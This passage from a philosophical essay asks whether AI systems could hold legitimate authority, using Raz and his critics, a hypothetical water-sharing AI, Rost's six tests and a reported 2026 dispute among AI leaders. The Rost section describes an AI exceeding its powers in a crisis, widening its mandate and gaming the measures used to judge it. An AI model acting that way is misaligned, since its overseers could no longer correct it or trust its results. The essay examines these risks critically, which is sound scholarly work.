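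The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and once the software was in use, the patients whom doctors examined without it may have been unusual. The difference remained, though, after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The software didn't give orders, so the doctors seem to have lost some of their skill merely by having help. Cyr lists loss of skill among the possible effects of automation, along with complacency and a weaker awareness of what is going on. If county officials stopped making evacuation decisions, they might get worse at noticing when the program had made a bad one.

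*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that might leave people with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. They found severe potential for these effects in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but substantially more often when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. In some cases Claude had written entire personal messages, which users appeared to have sent word for word.

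A transcript can show that a conversation was risky, but usually not what happened to the person afterwards. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment, which bears directly on how people might judge an AI authority. If the developer of the career system used students' ratings to improve it, they might end up rewarding the conversations in which students left the most decisions to the system.

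### Who answers for the order?

Suppose the woman obeys, the storm turns away, and her mother dies of heat and exhaustion in the car on a jammed road. The woman wants to know why the county sent them out and wants somebody to answer for it.

Answering for an order can mean explaining it. The storm model can't explain its order, and even the forecasters who use the model couldn't say why it was wrong. The county could add a chatbot to write an explanation, but that explanation might have little to do with how the model arrived at the order.

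More often, answering for something means accepting blame, apologising and making amends. A program can print an apology, but it has no money to pay her and no reputation it cares about. The county could switch it off, but that would be closer to a repair than a punishment. A future system might be able to answer in this sense if it had interests of its own and could understand what it had done. Lazar thinks a system can exercise power without being a moral agent. A system could therefore have a great deal of power over people and be unable to answer for any of it.

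Several of Raz's critics would conclude that the program has no authority. Darwall would require the woman to be accountable to it, and she would hardly owe it an explanation if she stayed. Adams requires a commander to accept responsibility, which the program could not do. If Owens is right that obeying a command transfers responsibility, a command that nobody gave may leave her responsible for a decision she didn't make. Even Raz, as Kirby notes, held that the duty to obey an authority is in some sense owed to the authority. If she stays and calls for help at midnight, she may wrong the crew who come for her, and perhaps the county, but it is hard to see how she could wrong the program.

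The makers can answer, but there are several of them. Google DeepMind has announced that it is making the model open source, so a contractor could build an evacuation program on it without the company's involvement. The contractor should answer for errors in its own code, such as confusing feet with metres, and the county should answer if it set the trigger too low. Blame is harder to assign if somebody relied on the model for the strength of storms, where it is not clearly better than the official forecast. The company, the contractor and the county could then each blame the other two.

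The county could avoid some of this by requiring an official to adopt each order as her own, with enough time to read it and the power to withdraw it. Like the bail judges, she would find it hard to know when to overrule an algorithm, and at three in the morning she might sign whatever appeared on the screen. But the woman would know whom to ask, and the order would have whatever authority the county has. The AI, like the forecaster, would provide reasons to believe that the sea is coming. Similarly, pilots have a duty to follow TCAS because aviation rules made by people require it.

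The student's school couldn't make the career system's directive binding by having the headteacher sign it, because she has no authority over his choice of career.

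## Could the same argument justify rule by AI?

The woman below the coast road and the student with the cello each dealt with an AI system as an individual. A government directs millions of people. Most of them never chose it, and they disagree about what it should do. If an AI system judged public questions better than any parliament, someone might argue from Raz's premises that it ought to govern.

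In a hypothetical valley, forty thousand people draw their water from one river. An elected board shares it out, but the board tends to promise farmers more than the river holds, and in dry summers the wells at the lower end fail. If an AI system could share the water better, would the inhabitants have a duty to follow its orders?

### Some people, some matters

On Raz's account, the system's authority would vary with the person and the subject. Most of the inhabitants can't predict how much water the river will carry in August, so they would probably follow their own reasons better by keeping to the system's limits. A retired hydrologist may still have better information about her own well than the system has. The system would have no authority to order anyone to have fewer children, even if that would save water. If it ordered the flooding of a hamlet for a second reservoir, it would face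 the problem Kirby raised about dissenters, because some people would reject the order after thinking hard about it.

So Raz's test would give the system authority over some people on some matters, not a general right to rule. The test doesn't give existing states a general right either. But if the system did better than nearly everyone on water, then roads, then taxes, it might end up with authority over most of what governments now do.

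The need for coordination makes this more likely. The valley needs one irrigation rota, as the fishing village needed one closed season. If the upper farms followed the AI's rota and the lower farms followed the board's, the river might run dry even if each rota was sound on its own. The hydrologist should keep to the common rota even if she could draw up a better one. Since the water supply limits how much people can plant and build, whoever coordinates the river also has a reason to want a say in farming and housing.

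That is an argument for a single source of directives, but the source doesn't have to be the most intelligent one. The inhabitants already pay attention to the board, and an AI that half of them ignored would coordinate them worse than a mediocre board they all obeyed. The board could also adopt the AI's rota as its own.

### Deciding together

Hershovitz (2003) argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test leaves out how a government reaches its decisions, which matters to people. They may object to a decision that officials made behind closed doors even if they think it was a good one. Patients, by contrast, don't mind whether a doctor has read the research herself or asked a colleague, provided the treatment is right.

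Hershovitz also thinks Raz's question of when some people may rule others fits democracies badly. A couple can decide together where to live, and a football team can decide which tournament to enter. The decision they made together then binds each member, within limits. He suggests that laws can bind citizens in a similar way in a well-constructed democracy.

Hershovitz gives several reasons for wanting people to take part in government. Governments shape people's lives, so anyone who has no say in government has less control over her own life. Experts on moral and political questions are much harder to identify than experts on medicine, so treating people as equals means letting them share in such decisions. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". A government could therefore pass Raz's test and be illegitimate, or fail it and be legitimate.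 If the valley's board chose a slightly inferior rota after open hearings and a fair vote, the inhabitants might have a duty to follow it and no duty to follow the AI's better one.

Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz can't distinguish a sound decision reached democratically from an identical decision reached another way, such as by very accurate anonymous polling. Democracy would then be a "consolation prize", which people could justifiably abolish once more competent rulers were available. Philosophers call such rulers epistocrats, and an AI system might be a better candidate than any human.

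Rondel also considers citizens who have never voted for a winning party. If they voted for whichever party they thought would govern best, they must think that every election produced the wrong result. They can still accept the results because elections are fair, but hardly because elections reliably pick the best party.

### What good results can justify

Raz replied briefly to this kind of objection in 2006. He wrote that if people have a duty to obey whoever a majority elects, that simply shows that elected governments meet his conditions. On this view, the value of deciding together is one of the reasons the inhabitants already have, and they act on it by obeying the board. The AI would then fail the test even though its rota is better.

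Hershovitz had already rejected a similar reply because it would make Raz's test empty. Any true rival theory could be counted among people's reasons, so the test could never conflict with it. He also points out that Raz didn't treat career choice this way. Raz could have said that people never do better by letting a government choose their careers, but instead he made such choices an exception to the test.

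That suggests another way for Raz to make room for democracy. The independence condition protects matters that a person should decide for herself, and he could extend it to matters that a community should decide for itself. If Rondel reads him correctly, this would depart from his own view, because he denied that the condition applies to political authorities.

Someone who cares mainly about results could also accept that participation has value and ask how much. Raz himself thought it might justify "some shortfall" in how well a government performs. Suppose two hundred households lose their water for a week each summer under the board, and only twenty would under the AI. Many people would accept that difference in return for a vote, but few would accept a board whose mistakes poisoned twenty people a year. Hershovitz agrees that a fair procedure can lose its claim to obedience if it keeps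 producing disasters, and says only that he would probably tolerate more shortfall than Raz would.

Fairness is not enough by itself either. Tossing a coin would be a perfectly fair way for the inhabitants to choose between two rotas, but Rondel calls such methods perfectly ludicrous.

The remaining disagreement is about what follows when people have no say. The lack of a say might make a government worse, as a shortage of engineers does, or it might remove the government's right to be obeyed. The second view seems more plausible for the hamlet than for the rota. Nearly everyone in the valley wants the wells to stay full, so they can agree on what a good rota would achieve, but they have no comparable standard for deciding whether a reservoir is worth the loss of a three-hundred-year-old hamlet.

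Another democratic objection is that a government must be justifiable to every reasonable citizen, and rule by experts can't be, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Mulligan replies in *Social Theory and Practice* that such objections would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government.

Perhaps the inhabitants could settle the matter by voting to put the AI in charge. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that a government's legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation, and that a superintelligent system's authorisation would become unconditional because nobody would be qualified to resist its judgement. This inference seems hasty, since voters often dismiss ministers whom they couldn't defeat in an argument. The practical danger may be greater, because after thirty years under the AI the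 inhabitants might still have the right to dismiss it but have nobody who could manage the river.

### An AI ruler and the usual objections

Many objections to epistocracy are about the people who would rule. In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) argues that we cannot identify which voters are politically competent. An AI ruler might avoid that difficulty, at least on questions where its predictions have a public record, and it needn't have relatives to favor when awarding government contracts.

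Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. But Donahue objects that under any form of epistocracy, including rule by AI, a people as a whole would lack adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement, even though individuals could still be brave or kind.

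The abolition of the British slave trade in 1807 might be an achievement of this kind. It followed two decades of campaigning, during which hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. If an AI had banned the trade, the British could have been glad, but they would have had much less to be proud of.

The same example suggests a strong reply. If an AI had banned the trade when the campaign began, hundreds of thousands of Africans would have been spared from being shipped into slavery. It is hard to believe that they should have waited so that the British could achieve something. Donahue could answer that a people needs opportunities for moral achievement in general, which doesn't require leaving every injustice for it to correct. That is reasonable, but it makes the objection a matter of degree, and the objection would then allow an AI that stepped in only when the harm was very great.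 The objection also shows that something valuable would be missing under AI rule, which isn't quite the same as showing that nobody would have a duty to obey.

Another common complaint is that nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its decisions. The philosopher John Danaher used it to argue against algocracy, or rule by algorithms. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of obligations to the public and violations of the public's rights. For example, a minister who closes a well and hides the reason may breach a duty to explain. But algorithms don't seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant way, so Volkov concludes that standards designed for human governments apply to them with less force. Volkov isn't defending algocracy, but thinks its critics need a different basis for calling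 it illegitimate.

The best reply is probably that the duties belong to the people who install the algorithm. If a farmer has a right to know why the board closed her well, the board can't remove that right by giving the decision to a system that can't answer to her. A landlord who replaces the caretaker with an automatic boiler still owes his tenants heating. This reply wouldn't work if an AI ruled and no person was responsible for it. But it would be odd to claim that such an AI had a right to be obeyed when it couldn't owe anything in return.

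Lazar asks more of those who hold power than good results. They must use it for the right purposes, follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. An AI that took control of the river without anyone's authorisation would fail the last requirement, even if its rota was excellent and it treated every farm consistently.

Emergencies raise some doubt about this requirement. If a passing nurse takes charge after a road accident, people should do what she says, even though nobody appointed her. A defender of AI rule could say that dry wells are an emergency too. But the nurse gives up control when the ambulance arrives, whereas a government keeps it, so who holds power matters much more in a government's case.

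### Six tests for a superhuman authority

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a system far more capable than any human institution, under fairly favourable conditions. It has authority over a single area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Existing governments keep all their other powers, can override or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate at intervals. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He evaluates it on six dimensions:

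| Dimension | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can citizens contest and control its power over them? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't cope? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
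| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | Must it explain its decisions and face consequences? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would occur in any version of the arrangement. His central claim is that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Few legislators could run a central bank, but with help from economists they can see whether it has met its inflation target. They can also question and replace its officials, even if those officials explain their decisions badly. Rost argues that with a vastly superior AI these safeguards would weaken together, because they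 all depend on people being able to judge the AI's performance.

Rost thinks Raz's account offers the most promising route to legitimacy for such a system, since people would have to assess only its record, not its reasoning. But the system would change the conditions they needed to compare it with the board. After ten years of AI management, nobody in the valley could say how the board would have handled the latest drought. The system might also influence the measures people used to judge it. If they counted dry wells, it could keep the wells full by draining a marsh that nobody monitored.

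He also describes how a limited mandate might grow. Legislatures that saw the system succeed could voluntarily give it more work. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers and get approval afterwards because it had done well. It could also point out that its area was connected to others, as the river is to farming and housing. Each extension might seem sensible when people agreed to it.

The most serious objection to Rost's argument is that he has chosen the result in advance. He takes his tests from theories that require citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do, and applies them to something he defines as beyond their understanding. Rost answers that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and the sentencing software used in Wisconsin doing poorly on legitimacy. He adds that a failure may reveal a limit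 in the theory as well as a fault in the AI.

The first answer shows that the tests give different results for different institutions, but not that a vastly superior system could ever have passed the test of legitimacy. The second answer concedes a good deal to the objection. Someone who thinks good outcomes are enough could accept Rost's whole analysis and conclude that citizens don't need to understand their rulers. But citizens would still need to know whether the outcomes were good, and Rost's worry about the system's record applies to that too.

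Rost suggests that several systems with different aims might check one another. This would help if one broke down, and perhaps if one tried to exceed its powers. But if two disagreed about whether to flood the hamlet, people would still have to decide which to believe. His results also depend on the size of the gap in ability. A system that was merely better than the board at managing water, and whose results people could check, might be more like a central bank.

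### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Supporters of this view compared it to self-driving cars, saying that it makes sense to drive much less once people know from the figures that the cars are safer than human drivers.

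Mills also reported that in February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said of "life-critical" cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

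Two of Anthropic's rivals had spoken against a handover without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

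Amodei responded on the day the Axios report appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its story. Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits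 Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

The employees' reported view resembles the argument for AI rule that people might draw from Raz, because it bases authority on better results. Amodei, Wang and Altman all publicly reject that inference for society as a whole. Amodei's remark about legitimacy is especially close to Hershovitz's view, since it implies that a government needs more than good decisions.

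His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful. A self-driving car gives its passenger no orders to obey. A law banning people from driving would be a directive, but a legislature could pass it without giving the car any authority.

The distinction is harder to apply to a task that settles what other people get. Opening or closing a sluice is a task, but whoever decides when to do it all summer also decides whose crops survive. An AI could do this without giving anyone an order. The inhabitants could keep it from governing only if they decided for themselves which farms got water first in a drought and could tell whether the system had followed their decision.

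### Wolff's verdict

Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Wolff would reply that, in any state large enough to need AI, those processes don't give the government a right to be obeyed. His position therefore implies that no state has a right to rule, whether or not AI runs it.

His one exception, unanimous direct democracy, might even allow an AI some authority. The inhabitants could vote unanimously for principles for sharing water and appoint an AI to apply them, as Wolff's arbitration board did. They would then have a duty to accept its rulings, unless Wolff insisted that the judge must be a person. But forty thousand people are unlikely to agree on much, and if they could agree only on something as vague as "share the water fairly", the AI would be choosing the principles itself.

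People who accept Wolff's view can still care who governs them. An anarchist in the valley could keep to the AI's rota because the wells would otherwise run dry, just as Wolff obeyed British law on holiday. She could also campaign to keep the elected board, on the grounds that people who argue about the river at its meetings get some practice in taking responsibility for what happens to it. But she couldn't say that the board, unlike the AI, had a right to her obedience.
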